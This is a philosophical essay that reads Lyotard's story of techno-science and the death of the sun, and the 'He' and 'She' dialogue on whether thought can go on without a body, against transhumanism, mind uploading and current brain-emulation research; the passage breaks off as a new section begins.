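# Lyotard on techno-science and the death of the sun, read against transhumanism and longtermism

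## The death of the sun in Lyotard's writings, 1987 to 1993

Jean-François Lyotard (1924–1998) was a French philosopher. His best-known book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean François Lyotard* (2018), is *The Postmodern Condition* (1979), a report on the state of knowledge that he wrote at the request of a public body in Quebec. In lectures and essays between 1987 and 1993, he repeatedly told a story in which the sun will die and all scientific and technical research is preparing to get thought off the Earth before then.

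Transhumanism and longtermism address some of the same subjects as Lyotard's story. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits, including ageing and death. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the most important one. The question is whether Lyotard's story and his objections to it count against either view. Commentators have already applied the story to transhumanism, and *The End of Time* (Woodward, 2012) discusses an attempt by the philosopher Keith Ansell Pearson. Longtermism got its name only after Lyotard's death, so a comparison with it has to start from the texts themselves.

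Lyotard makes his fullest argument about the death of the sun in "Can Thought Go On Without a Body?", an essay reprinted in *The Inhuman* (1991). It began as a seminar session at the University of Siegen in Germany, for which the book's preface gives no year. According to the preface, the essay was first printed in English in the journal *Discourse* in 1987, but a library record lists it in the October 1988 issue. The French edition of *The Inhuman* also appeared in 1988, so 1988 is the safer date for the essay. "Time Today", a lecture in the same book, is based on a paper that Lyotard gave in Munich in July 1987. "A Postmodern Fable" was published in French in 1993 and in English in 1997.

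### The argument of "He"

"Can Thought Go On Without a Body?" has two speakers, whom Lyotard calls only "He" and "She", and neither simply speaks for him. Manghani, in *Lyotard's Brain and/or the Mathematical Universe*, takes them for an engineer and a philosopher. This fits well enough, though the engineer also knows Husserl's work.

"He" opens by teasing philosophers. They prize questions that nobody can answer, he says, and call a question technical once somebody answers it. Meanwhile the sun is aging. "He" says it has 4.5 billion years left and is a little past the middle of its life, like a man in his early forties who can expect to reach eighty.

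Philosophers object to talk of an absolute end on the grounds that thinking of a limit requires being on both sides of it, so whatever has ended still exists in the mind of whoever thinks of it as over. "He" accepts this for ordinary deaths. Even novels about nuclear war leave one survivor to write things down. The death of the sun removes both the survivor and the ground the survivor would have stood on, so no mind will remain to know that it happened. "He" therefore calls it the "sole serious question to face humanity today" and considers wars, politics and philosophical debates insignificant beside it, because they will have been futile if thinking stops for good.

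That last inference is the weakest in the speech. A war matters to the people caught in it whether or not anyone remembers it in five billion years, and "He" gives no argument that things need a permanent witness to matter.

"He" then attacks the idea that thought is at home in the world. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the study of experience as people live it), treated the Earth as the fixed ground of all experience. "He" answers that, physically, the Earth is a temporary arrangement of matter and energy, and so is thought, which he calls "a smile on the surface of matter". In his view, people can either go on philosophising and leave the physical disaster to others, or try to prevent it by physical means.

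The second course leads to the main thesis. "He" says that the task is to simulate the conditions of life and thought so that thinking remains materially possible after the sun has gone, and that this work has been under way for some time. According to "He", nothing else is at stake in current research, from dietetics and genetics to astrophysics and computing, even where the immediate purpose appears to be health, war or production. This makes sense only as a claim about where the whole process is heading. It is plainly false as a claim about motives, since hardly anyone who studies diet is thinking about the death of the sun, but "He" supports it with a definition of technology that leaves motives out.

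On this definition, a material system is technological if it filters information useful to its survival, stores and processes that information, and acts on its surroundings to keep itself going. Even tiny algae at the edge of a tidepool qualify. Humans differ from algae by degree. They have a larger memory, finer rules for processing information and, above all, a language they can use to examine its own rules and work out new ones. Lyotard therefore writes that humans did not invent technology and that it was "rather the other way around".

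Lyotard describes the body as the hardware of human thought and language as its software. Philosophy may be the most elaborate thing the software does, but it still needs a living body, and when the hardware burns, the software is lost too. So the problem for techno-science, Lyotard's word for science and technology working as one enterprise and judged by performance, is to find hardware for this software that does not depend on the conditions of life on Earth.

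"Without a body" here means only without the living terrestrial organism, and "He" is explicit that some hardware must remain. Engineers could either build hardware that needs none of the biochemical compounds that sunlight makes possible on Earth, or learn to produce those compounds elsewhere. Either way, the result must run on energy available in the cosmos generally. "He" calls this solution "very simple" in theory, then raises the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's objection that human thinking does not work by binary logic, which is where "She" takes up the conversation.

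The astronomy needs correcting, because the sun has too little mass to explode. In about five billion years it will exhaust the hydrogen in its core, swell into a red giant and end as a white dwarf. Long before then it will grow brighter and, by the usual estimates, make Earth uninhabitable in about one billion years. The argument still holds with this earlier deadline, but it is somewhat less dramatic, because a slow warming is hardly the "pure event" that "He" describes.

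### Capital and the complete memory

"Time Today" drops the dialogue and retells the story as a history of memory. Lyotard borrows the term "monad" from the seventeenth-century philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who used it for a simple unit that registers the world more or less completely. The extremes are God, who retains everything, including what is still in the future for everyone else, and a material point, which passes on each impulse as it arrives and keeps nothing. Human minds lie in between. The more a monad remembers, the more it can place between an event and its own reaction, and the less any event can surprise it, so a complete monad would have nothing left to learn.

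Traditional cultures also stored information, mostly in stories, but their memory stayed tied to a place and a people. Electronic memory is tied to neither, and Lyotard says it ultimately belongs to nobody. If the exodus from the solar system succeeds, it will save this memory, the "most complete monad", and humanity will have been its temporary carrier.

Money works in a similar way. In an exchange, one party hands over goods now on the condition that the other's later payment is so well guaranteed that it might as well have happened already. Insurance and securities serve the same purpose. The longer the gap between delivery and payment, the greater the risk that something unplanned happens. Lyotard concludes that money is time stored to control the future. Societies save it, even when this does most people no good, because the system can then put more into research and development. On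 this view, capital is an "effect, observable on the earth, of a cosmic process of complexification".

Simons (2022), in *Jean-François Lyotard and Postmodern Technoscience*, uses that sentence to correct a common reading of Lyotard. Lyotard had long attacked performativity, the rule that knowledge must make some system more efficient, and many readers took this as an attack on capitalism. Simons argues that capitalism is only the latest form of a drive to efficiency that Lyotard extends back beyond human history. The lecture supports this reading, since Lyotard adds there that one could even say the desire for profit is this same process acting on the nervous centres of the brain.

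Lyotard usually calls the process development, a growth in complexity that has no purpose, with humans as its carriers. In physics terms it is negentropy, a local increase in order against entropy, the tendency of energy to spread into disorder. Abel, in *Transhumanisme*, finds "Time Today" original because most people who worry about the end of the universe worry about entropy, while Lyotard worries more about negentropy that has run out of control.

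### "A Postmodern Fable"

The longest version of the story begins about four billion years ago. Woodward sets out its stages, which all follow one rule. A closed system uses up its energy and collapses, while an open system lasts longer because it draws energy from outside, and more complex open systems do this better.

Living cells are the first such systems on Earth. They multiply by splitting in two, which yields near copies. Sexual reproduction then combines two genetic codes at random, so offspring vary more and the species is more likely to survive. Humans are another improbable arrangement, which Lyotard calls as unlikely as a four-legged animal standing on its rear paws. Their language can refer to itself, which lets them keep a memory and criticise it, and their tools begin to improve in the same way. The Neolithic and industrial revolutions open up new sources of energy. Liberal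 democracy comes last, and it outcompetes closed hierarchies because an open society finds and exploits energy more efficiently.

In that last step, democracy wins a selection contest, as sexual reproduction did, and not because it is just. The only remaining obstacle is the death of the sun, so research turns to escaping it. Lyotard's list of the fields involved, which Manghani quotes in full, includes logic, monetary theory, astronautics, sports technology and "potential literature", a French school of writing under formal constraints. All of them supposedly help to test, remodel or replace the human body so that the brain can run on whatever energy is available in space. The list reads as comic, and Lyotard probably meant it to. He says the story does not describe what "the Brain and its Human" will look like on the day of departure.

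### Why Lyotard does not hold the thesis

On page 6 of *The Inhuman*, Lyotard refuses to adopt the hypothesis of development. He attributes it to scientists, technologists and "their accredited philosophers", who use it to justify their work. Without claiming that it is false, he objects that it is metaphysics, a total account of the forces that move everything, of a kind that philosophy can no longer defend by argument. Such an account can still return from outside philosophy, as a fact, when institutions act on it. He calls development "the ideology of the present time", by which he means less a system of ideas than a power to make ideas real.

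Lyotard keeps the same distance in the later versions. At the end of the "Fable" he asks for reflection and says expressly that he is not asking for belief. Woodward points out that the narrator of an earlier draft is "the system" itself.

Lyotard's disavowal is not entirely consistent, however. In "Time Today" he says the whole hypothesis is foreign to his way of thinking, but two pages later, in theses he presents as his own, he writes that the "ultimate" motor of capitalism seems to be negentropy rather than human desire. Woodward plausibly explains Lyotard's use of the fable as a strategy of making the opponent as strong as possible so that any resistance has to be strong as well.

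Readers of *The Postmodern Condition* had a further reason to be puzzled. In that book, Lyotard defined the postmodern as "incredulity toward metanarratives". A metanarrative is a grand story, such as the emancipation of humanity, that justifies knowledge and gives history a goal. Lyotard's own story, which runs from the first cell to the last spaceship, looks like another metanarrative, and some critics have said so.

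Woodward collects Lyotard's reasons for denying that the solar fable is a metanarrative. A metanarrative has a subject, usually humanity, that has lost some original wholeness and will recover it through salvation or the full development of reason. The hero of the solar fable is energy, and humans are one of its passing forms. The ending emancipates nobody, and people cannot hope for it as Christians or Marxists hoped for theirs, because whatever escapes the sun's death may be neither human nor alive in a sense we would now recognise. Time in the fable is only a succession of physical changes, with no original wholeness for the end to restore.

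These points establish that the fable lacks the plot of a metanarrative. They are weaker evidence that it lacks a metanarrative's function, because Lyotard himself reports that politicians and managers justify their choices by appeal to development. Woodward calls the fable a metanarrative's "shadow", which seems about right, because people still use it to justify things after they stop expecting it to redeem anyone.

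Lyotard's political objection is to this use. If the performance of the whole system is the only measure, people count only for what they add to it. Near the end of "Time Today", Lyotard concludes that it would then "seem reasonable" to abandon, or even actively destroy, the parts of humanity that look superfluous to the goal, and he gives the populations of the Third World as his example. Woodward finds the same worry behind the "Fable", where only success in natural selection makes liberal democracy legitimate and a society that performs badly has no grounds for objecting. The objection applies only to those who value people solely as contributors to the survival of complexity, and Lyotard names nobody who has argued for abandoning the Third World on that ground.

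### The two inhumans

Lyotard distinguishes two kinds of inhumanity, one belonging to the system of development and the other inside each person, an unformed remainder of childhood. He declines to defend humanity because he thinks humanists treat "man" as a value that nobody may question.

He explains the second kind through education. A kitten is a cat within hours of birth, but a child is born unable to speak, stand or calculate its own advantage, and adults have to bring it up into language and common reason. If nothing of childhood remained after that process, Lyotard argues, adults would not have to struggle all their lives to conform to institutions, and they would have neither the power to criticise those institutions nor the temptation to escape them. Literature, the arts and philosophy also carry traces of this remainder.

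Lyotard admits that he once believed the inhumanity of the system could give expression to this other inhumanity, and now calls that a mistake. He probably has *Libidinal Economy* (1974) in mind, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treated capitalism as liberating because it overthrows inherited institutions. By the late 1980s he thinks the system's speed makes people forget whatever escapes it. Development requires saving time, and going fast means keeping only the information that will be useful later. It takes time to feel one's way back towards the unformed part of a person through writing and reading.

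For Lyotard, the only politics left is resistance to the first inhuman in the name of the second. He expects little from it. In "Time Today" he concedes that resisting the great monad will not change the role modern culture gives to art and literature, which is to distract people from the pressure of controlled time. He still recommends resistance because he understands thinking as receiving something for which the mind has not prepared.

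## What "She" asks of a mind without a body

"He" first raises the objection that a mind needs a body, at the end of his speech. He takes it from Hubert Dreyfus, who had been criticising artificial intelligence since his 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. "She" accepts the objection but thinks it does not go far enough.

### Dreyfus's objection

Lyotard has "He" present Dreyfus's argument that computers disappoint because they run on binary logic, whereas human thinking starts from vague, hypothetical patterns. People notice what is happening at the edge of a situation and can tell what matters without first checking every fact against their goal. "He" compares this with what Immanuel Kant called reflective judgement, in which the mind judges without a rule and may work one out afterwards from the results.

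"He" then ties this way of thinking to the body. Such thinking proceeds by analogy ("as p is to q, so r is to s"), whereas a computer proceeds by "if ... then". The eye finds its way around a visual field in the same way, with no rule set in advance for what to look for. The body is therefore more than hardware for thought, since each is a model of how the other works. "He" therefore rejects the "separability" of intelligence, a principle he attributes to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam had argued that a mental state is defined by its role in a system, so the same mind could run on quite different materials.

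This last step is too quick, because two things can be analogous and still exist separately. At most, "He" has shown that an artificial mind would need some kind of body, and he himself advises engineers to take the human body as their model.

The complaint about binary logic also confuses the chip with the program running on it. An artificial neural network is a program that adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until its outputs fit its examples. It runs on ordinary binary chips, but nobody writes down the rules it ends up following. "He" even lists Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's model of the neuron among the culprits, and today's neural networks descend from that model.

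Manghani observes in *Lyotard's Brain and/or the Mathematical Universe* that "He"'s description of human thought could now describe deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Manghani's examples include AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A Go board has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible configurations, too many for any program to win by checking them all. The likeness is imperfect, because AlphaGo needed an enormous number of practice games, whereas Dreyfus thought people could often do without trial and error.

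Mathematics is a harder test, because nobody has a rule for finding the proof of an open problem. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to the Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the company formulated its results fully in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

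Checking a proof in Lean is the kind of rule-bound work that "He" expects of computers. AI systems now also search for proofs, which is not rule-bound in the same way, by trying one route after another and making use of their failures. Dreyfus's account gave little reason to expect this. His prediction about the limits of machines now looks much weaker, although his description of how people think may still be right.

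### A machine in its data

"She" starts from the experience of seeing. A viewer sees one side of an object and expects the others. The area around the point of focus is blurred and not yet explored, and the viewer retains something of each glance while anticipating the next. The viewer can recognise the object but never finishes seeing it. "She" finds the same in writing, where a writer stops without finishing and has as much left to say as at the beginning.

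She concludes that a thinking machine would have to "be in its data just as the eye is in the visual field". She adds that simulating the results of vision or writing fairly well would not be enough. Without a body in this sense, whatever survives the sun's death will be "a poor binarized ghost" of thought. She wonders whether it is even consistent to program an experience that defies programmes, but she does not want research to stop, and she tells "He" to give it a try.

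Noah Roderick, who teaches rhetoric and the philosophy of science at Örebro University, explains this demand in "Suffering Thinking Machines" (*Parrhesia*, 2025). He gives the example of a self-driving car, which processes several streams of data in parallel, plots them, and makes weighted guesses about what an object is. An animal, by contrast, moves around among the things it perceives, and so learns about a world that includes itself. Roderick connects this with the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols could mean something to the system that handles them and not only to the people who read its output.

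Roderick's evidence about language models is now dated. When Roderick asked GPT-3.5 how a refrigerator is like an integer, it replied at once that both are containers that hold something constant. Roderick admits having no better answer, but objects that the model had only associated words statistically. Roderick also cites a test in which GPT-4 named Tom Cruise's mother 79% of the time but, given her name, named her son only 33% of the time.

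Roderick also remarked that the big advances in AI had come separately from any in robotics. That separation may be narrowing. Manghani gives the example of Meta Motivo, a 2024 model that controls a simulated humanoid body. It can perform new tasks, such as reaching a pose or tracking a motion, without further training.

Whether such a model is "in its data" depends on what the phrase means. If it means only that a system's own movements change what it receives next, any working robot qualifies. Even a language model fits her second example to some extent, because it writes from inside an unfinished text and each word changes what can plausibly follow. But "She" also requires the blur and the uncertainty, and what she calls a "faith in the inexhaustibility of the perceivable". A success rate cannot measure that, so her question would remain open even if the humanoid never failed at a task.

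This limits her argument, because if no performance could ever satisfy the demand, failing to satisfy it gives no reason to expect poor performance.

### Suffering and waiting

"She" next demands that the machine suffer. Words carry meanings from their earlier uses, she says, so a written sentence never expresses quite what the writer meant. To find a better one, the writer has to hold back the phrases that come easily. "She" compares this to the way a Japanese warrior-artist empties the mind before doing calligraphy, or an actor before acting. It hurts because the person gives up enjoying something they already have.

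"She" therefore thinks it is wrong to describe thinking as the selection of data, because the data are still only "givable" and the mind has to wait for them. In her view, we are comfortable in what people have already thought, and only discomfort drives us beyond it. She asks of machines without discomfort, "why would they ever start thinking?", since even a well-stocked memory would give them no reason to go beyond what has already been thought.

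It is hard to tell whether she means felt pain or only a structure of waiting and incompleteness. Her talk of hurt and lost enjoyment suggests felt pain. But she denies that the pain is a symptom reaching the mind from outside. She calls it thought itself "deciding to be patient", and "a suffering of time", which could describe a structure. Bryan Lueck's account of Lyotard's idea of the event supports reading it as felt pain, because he describes an event as a felt disruption, an encounter with something we cannot adequately put into signs.

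Roderick also thinks that a true thinking machine would have to feel itself waiting, and uses the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle to explain why. An organism keeps a model of itself in its surroundings. Friston uses "free energy" to mean surprise, the difference between what this model predicts and what the senses detect. The organism tries to reduce it by gathering more information and improving the model, and according to Friston's theory, conscious experience begins in that effort. Roderick concludes that Lyotard's complete monad, the memory that retains everything, would have all knowledge but would not think, because it could never be surprised.

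This is a good argument against the complete monad but a poor one for suffering, because surprise need not involve suffering. A language model learns by reducing the gap between the next word it predicts and the word that comes next, and we can explain this without assuming that the gap hurts. Current machines already have some suffering if the term means a structure of incompleteness, but they may have none if it means felt pain, and their output would not settle whether they feel any.

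"She" anticipates part of this when she imagines "He" replying that suffering scarcely matters as long as the machines achieve the right relation to what is not yet given. She answers only that this is "a hardly credible proposition". That was perhaps reasonable in the 1980s, when the field was struggling and, as Roderick notes, research funding had dried up.

The use of AI in mathematics makes it much less reasonable to claim that thought requires suffering. "She" says that combining symbols by fixed rules is hardly thinking, but allows that it comes much closer when there is no rule at the start and one has to be looked for and awaited. The search for an unknown proof fits that description. So either an AI system suffers while it searches for a proof, which nobody has shown, or a machine that does not suffer can contribute something new. She could reply that the machine was not thinking,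 even if its result was new. But that would make her claim true by definition, and she would lose her best reason for it, which was that the unthought would never emerge without suffering.

"She" asks why a machine would start thinking. This is easy to answer as long as people are around, because they give it a goal and a prompt. This motive comes from outside, but human beings did not choose their original motives either. After the sun's death, however, there may be nobody left to write prompts, and a motive that people once supplied would have to keep working without them. "She" thinks the machine needs desire for that.

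### Desire and the differend of gender

Language can refer to itself, which lets thinkers go beyond what is in front of them. According to "She", desire drives them to do so, and desire comes from sexual difference. No body or mind is complete. Each sex carries something of the other, since otherwise nobody would know what is missing. She complains that contemporary couples treat sex as a contract for shared enjoyment and let it lapse at the first sign of lack. She sees this as techno-science training people to neglect the difference they carry inside them.

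She supposes that people have an unconscious lack beneath the one they feel. For this she relies on Sigmund Freud, who described how an experience can affect a person without leaving a memory. She suggests that sexual difference affects thought in this way and turns a neutral experience of incompleteness into a demand. So, in her view, the machines on their interstellar voyage will need to run on "the irremediable differend of gender" as well as radiation. In Lyotard's vocabulary, a differend is a conflict that nobody can settle fairly because the parties share no common rule of judgement.

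"She" is not sure that the difference has to be sexual. She says she does not know whether sexual difference is a difference in being itself, and asks how anyone could know. She also calls it a "paradigm" of incompleteness, which allows for other cases.

Roderick concedes that some of Lyotard's language about gender lacks nuance and proposes to focus instead on the fact that agents are partly opaque to one another. If information flowed between them without loss, they would never misunderstand each other or need to gather their experiences into shared symbols. A body marked by difference resembles a semiconductor, whose resistance makes complex processing possible. Roderick argues that engineers would have to reproduce this opacity but could leave out human gender categories.

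That is a sensible repair, but it makes the requirement very easy to meet, since any two programs with private memories are partly opaque to each other. It also puts the difference between thinkers, whereas "She" places it within each thinker, in a body that thought cannot reach but that "launches thought". Roderick gets closer to this when drawing on the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who holds that a conscious "I" depends on a system's inability to look below the level of its own symbols. A neural network arguably has this inability too. Training changes its behaviour without leaving it a recollection of being trained, which is rather like the process that "She" borrows from Freud. But the causes of the network's behaviour can be hidden from it without its demanding or wanting anything.

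Some feminist readers would object to the substitution for a different reason. *Gender after Lyotard*, a 2007 collection edited by Margret Grebowicz, sets out to show that feminist theory's concerns were in Lyotard's writings all along. According to its publisher, feminist thinkers had largely ignored him. One chapter, *Differend, Sexual Difference, and the Sublime* (Slade, 2007), discusses the sublime, the experience of something that exceeds the mind's power to present it. Western aesthetics has almost always associated the sublime with the masculine and beauty with the feminine. Slade argues that the novelist Marguerite Duras and the philosopher Luce Irigaray rewrite Lyotard's version as a feminist sublime, which can resist what is oppressive in Western art and politics.

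Sexual difference in the essay is sublime in roughly this sense, since "She" says that no field of vision or thought can include it. If Slade is right about what feminists can do with the idea, Roderick's opacity is a poor replacement, because it has no history of oppression and gives nobody anything to resist. But the same point counts against Lyotard, whose dialogue gives engineering to the man and receptivity, suffering and sex to the woman. Duras and Irigaray set out to undo much the same division of roles.

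Desire might also survive in a form other than a sexed body. Phillips, in *Can Desire Go On Without A Body*, argues that desire does need a body but that a body of data is enough. Phillips's example is Empornium, a site where members exchanged pornographic files. Members had to share roughly half as much as they took, and those who fell short could only upload until they had restored the ratio. This made the exchange self-sustaining, and Phillips sees it as an early sign of desire moving out of flesh and into networks. But the desire was still the members', since the network only stored files and enforced the ratio. Phillips admits that human bodily desire drives such economies at present, and "She" asks about a time when there are no members.

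### Whether the incalculable can be calculated

In an essay written in January 2025 or later, Manghani objects that "She" is still too attached to the human and "not radical enough in her remarks upon difference". What people experience as incalculable may simply be too large for them to calculate.

One of Manghani's arguments uses "The Library of Babel", a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a library that contains every possible book. Each book has 410 pages of 40 lines, with 80 characters to a line, or 1,312,000 characters in total. With Borges's 25 symbols, there are 25 to the power of 1,312,000 possible books, or about 1 followed by 1.83 million zeros. This number is finite, so Manghani suggests that language is potentially a closed system and that for high-performance computing "the sums are within range".

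No computer could list every possible book one by one, since the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even a complete list would be useless, because it would contain every great novel along with every possible misprint of it, and someone would still have to find the right one. "She" was talking about that search when she said that selection is not choice.

Manghani also appeals to the physicist Max Tegmark, who holds that the universe is a mathematical structure. On this view, a person is a very complicated braid of particle paths through space and time, and pain might be a minor effect within the pattern. Even if Tegmark is right, this does not remove the pain. Manghani accepts that a mathematical structure could have pain encoded in it, so we can still ask which structures do.

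Manghani suggests, more modestly, that computing might also be a way of letting something "givable" come forward, since brains and computers both filter what reaches them and weigh probabilities. This is a stronger objection to what "She" argues, because it would make her contrast between waiting and processing a difference of degree.

### Entropy at the helm

Despite these demands, "She" disputes almost nothing in the cosmic story, and she grants that an intelligence freed from the human body could escape the sun. She also recognizes a difficulty in her position, since the body that keeps this intelligence from leaving is also our only model for the kind of complexity that ought to leave. She warns that "the pilot at the helm of spaceship Exodus will still be entropy" unless engineers prepare the machines for sexual difference.

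Taken literally, this means that a mind with no difference in it will run down even after it has escaped the sun. Roderick reports an experiment that looks very much like this, but uses it to make a point about self-reference. Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on text, then trained each new version on the output of the one before. They prompted each version with a passage about Revival architecture, and by the tenth round the model was producing nonsense about varieties of jackrabbits.

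A system that learns only from its own products can decay, but the remedy may be much more ordinary than suffering or gender. Fresh data from outside would help, and so would an independent check, such as a proof checker that keeps false proofs out of the training data. A spaceship could carry instruments to collect the data and software to run the checks. The system would then need desire only if, as "She" suspects, a machine that wants nothing would eventually stop looking.

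## Transhumanism and mind uploading, 1988 to 2026

An engineer who doubts that anyone can build desire into a machine could try copying a mind that already has it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed this in *Mind Children* (1988), published the same year as the French edition of *The Inhuman*. Copying the working structure of a brain into a computer so that the mind continues there is usually called mind uploading.

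### Moravec and the extropians

*After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article based on the book, describes the operation. The patient lies awake while a robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the brain and writes a program that models them. The patient can press a button to let the program's signals override the tissue's, and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer and starts on the next one. At the end the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the patient wakes up in a robot body. *Transgressing the Intellectual Status Quo* (Hogue, 2016) also describes a gentler route that Moravec proposed, in which a wearable computer records a person's perceptions, thoughts and memories until the record amounts to a mental clone.

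Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, calls uploading a solution to the "annoying certainty" that superintelligent machines will overtake people in every area. He wants to keep up with the machines, not to escape the death of the sun. Yet *After Life* ends very much as Lyotard's fable does. Uploaded minds trade memories until most of what anyone remembers happened to somebody else, and life, death and identity lose their present meaning. A single civilisation then spreads outward from the sun, "converting nonlife into mind". The patient had the operation to survive as an individual, but it is not obvious that any individual survives this process.

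The magazine *Extropy* also began in 1988, and in 1992 Max More and Tom Bell founded the Extropy Institute to promote its ideas. As Woodward explains, "extropy" means the opposite of entropy, much like Lyotard's negentropy, but extropians treat it as a value and want technology to promote it. They also drew political conclusions from it. *The grand narratives of democratic and libertarian transhumanism* (Mazarakis, 2016) quotes James Hughes, a transhumanist critic of the extropians, who said they first believed that markets create a free and dynamic order while the state is "entropic". Liberal democracy wins on similar grounds in Lyotard's fable.

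Woodward speculates that Lyotard may have picked up the story in California, where he held university posts in the 1980s while transhumanism was taking shape there.

### Scan, model, run

*Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned uploading into a research plan. Researchers would scan a particular brain in detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on suitable hardware. If the model is faithful enough, it will behave essentially like the original brain.

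They call this emulation because it reproduces the internal causes of a system's outward results, whereas a simulation reproduces only the results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model that learns from someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. Moravec's wearable recorder would have a milder form of the same problem, because even a very full record of a person's life leaves out most of what is in their brain.

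Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence or consciousness. The engineers would need only a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. This weakens the doubt "She" has about programming an experience that defies programmes, because the engineers would be copying the experience without having to write a program for it.

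Sandberg and Bostrom's plan also includes a body. One program simulates the body and another simulates its surroundings, or else the brain model controls a physical robot. A first, basic emulation could manage with few senses, but they consider a body important for a human mind that is to run for long, because people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days. The simulated body would also need some chemistry, since substances in the blood affect the brain and produce hunger and thirst. They estimate that simulating a body and a convincing world would take only a tiny fraction of the computing power that the brain model needs.

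### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Researchers had identified roughly 16,000 cells in it but had fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons. Images of an entire human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two trillion gigabytes.

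The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500, for the first map of a worm's nervous system, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Recording what the neurons do is harder. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling the individual cells apart. Researchers will therefore have to infer much of a large brain's activity from its structure, which they do not yet know how to do.

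The most advanced work is on small animals. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a 139,255-neuron model of a fruit fly's brain making a simulated body walk and groom itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that the fly cannot form a memory because the model has no rules for changing its connections. In September 2026 Google and its partners published a complete map of the male fruit fly's central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes as the largest brain map to date.

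Within days people had virtual flies playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of these demonstrations did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had been overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw. Mineault concludes that "we have not uploaded flies". The map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of each cell. An influential 2024 fly model by Shiu and colleagues produced some simple behaviour even though it gave every neuron the same properties and scaled all the connections by a single number found by trial and error.

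The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away". That estimate may be too cautious, because Sandberg and Bostrom expected that powerful AI could greatly accelerate neuroscience. They also expected AI to remove some of the reasons for emulating brains, though presumably not Moravec's.

### Ansell Pearson, Woodward and Hui

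Keith Ansell Pearson connected Lyotard's fable with transhumanism in *Viroid Life* (1997), an essay collection that Woodward discusses at length. Ansell Pearson complains that Lyotard gives capital a life and purpose of its own, and so produces the kind of metanarrative that Lyotard had earlier declared dead. In his view, transhumanists make the same mistake. They claim to be leaving humanity behind, but they read a human wish for purpose into the universe and then conclude that the universe was aiming at something like them. Ansell Pearson calls these new stories "as anthropomorphic as hell".

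Several of the objections are scientific. Natural selection has no general preference for complexity, and simple organisms often survive better than complicated ones. Evolution was not bound to produce anything like us either, since humans might never have evolved if the asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs had missed. Ansell Pearson also uses the work of the chemist Ilya Prigogine to argue that entropy and order are not simply opposed. When energy flows through a system, processes that increase entropy overall can also help to create local order, as when heated liquid in a pan forms regular cells.

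Woodward replies that Ansell Pearson has taken the fable too literally, because Lyotard tells it as a fantasy that the system has about itself. Woodward also thinks correcting the science is the weaker strategy, because transhumanists can accept the corrections and update their story, and almost any new finding will fit if they interpret it freely enough. Lyotard instead attacks the values in the story and the attempt to derive them from physics. Woodward compares this with Lyotard's response to Holocaust deniers, which did not rest on historical evidence alone because no amount of evidence conveys how great the wrong was.

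Woodward is right about Lyotard but undervalues the science. A transhumanist who accepted Ansell Pearson's corrections could no longer claim that the universe is bound to produce greater minds, and would then find it much harder to present harm to the people who lose out as necessary. Woodward's own example, the architecture critic Charles Jencks, shows this. Jencks finds a purpose in the growth of cosmic complexity and asks readers not to let nature's nasty side distract them from its beauty. The scientific objection and the objection to deriving values from physics both work well against him.

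They work less well against Moravec, who wants to upload so that he can go on learning and exploring. Many transhumanists similarly appeal to what Hogue calls morphological freedom, the right to modify oneself as one wishes. Someone can claim that right without any view about where the universe is going.

Mazarakis argues that even this more modest transhumanism is a metanarrative, because it still promises emancipation. Libertarians promise each person the freedom to alter their body, and democratic transhumanists promise everyone equal access to the technology. Both imagine a citizen much like today's, although the technology is supposed to change what a citizen is. This is a fair objection to their political plans, but the promise of emancipation also separates transhumanism from the solar fable, which makes no such promise.

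Yuk Hui, a philosopher of technology, is closer to Lyotard. In *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019), which Manghani quotes in *Lyotard’s Brain and/or the Mathematical Universe*, Hui calls the separation of thought from the organic body "a negative organology, or an extreme humanism". It is negative because it rejects the organic completely and aims to replace the body with something inorganic so that thinking can survive. It is presumably a humanism because it saves the capacity humanists value most, and an extreme one because it would give up everything else about human beings to do so. Hui's description fits "He" very well but is less accurate for brain emulation, whose designers plan to reproduce hunger and thirst.

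### A copied novelist

None of these commentators compares the demands of "She" with the 2008 plan, but the comparison is easy to make. We can imagine engineers faithfully copying a novelist's brain and running the copy with a simulated body in a simulated study, and assume for now that copying the structure preserves the mind.

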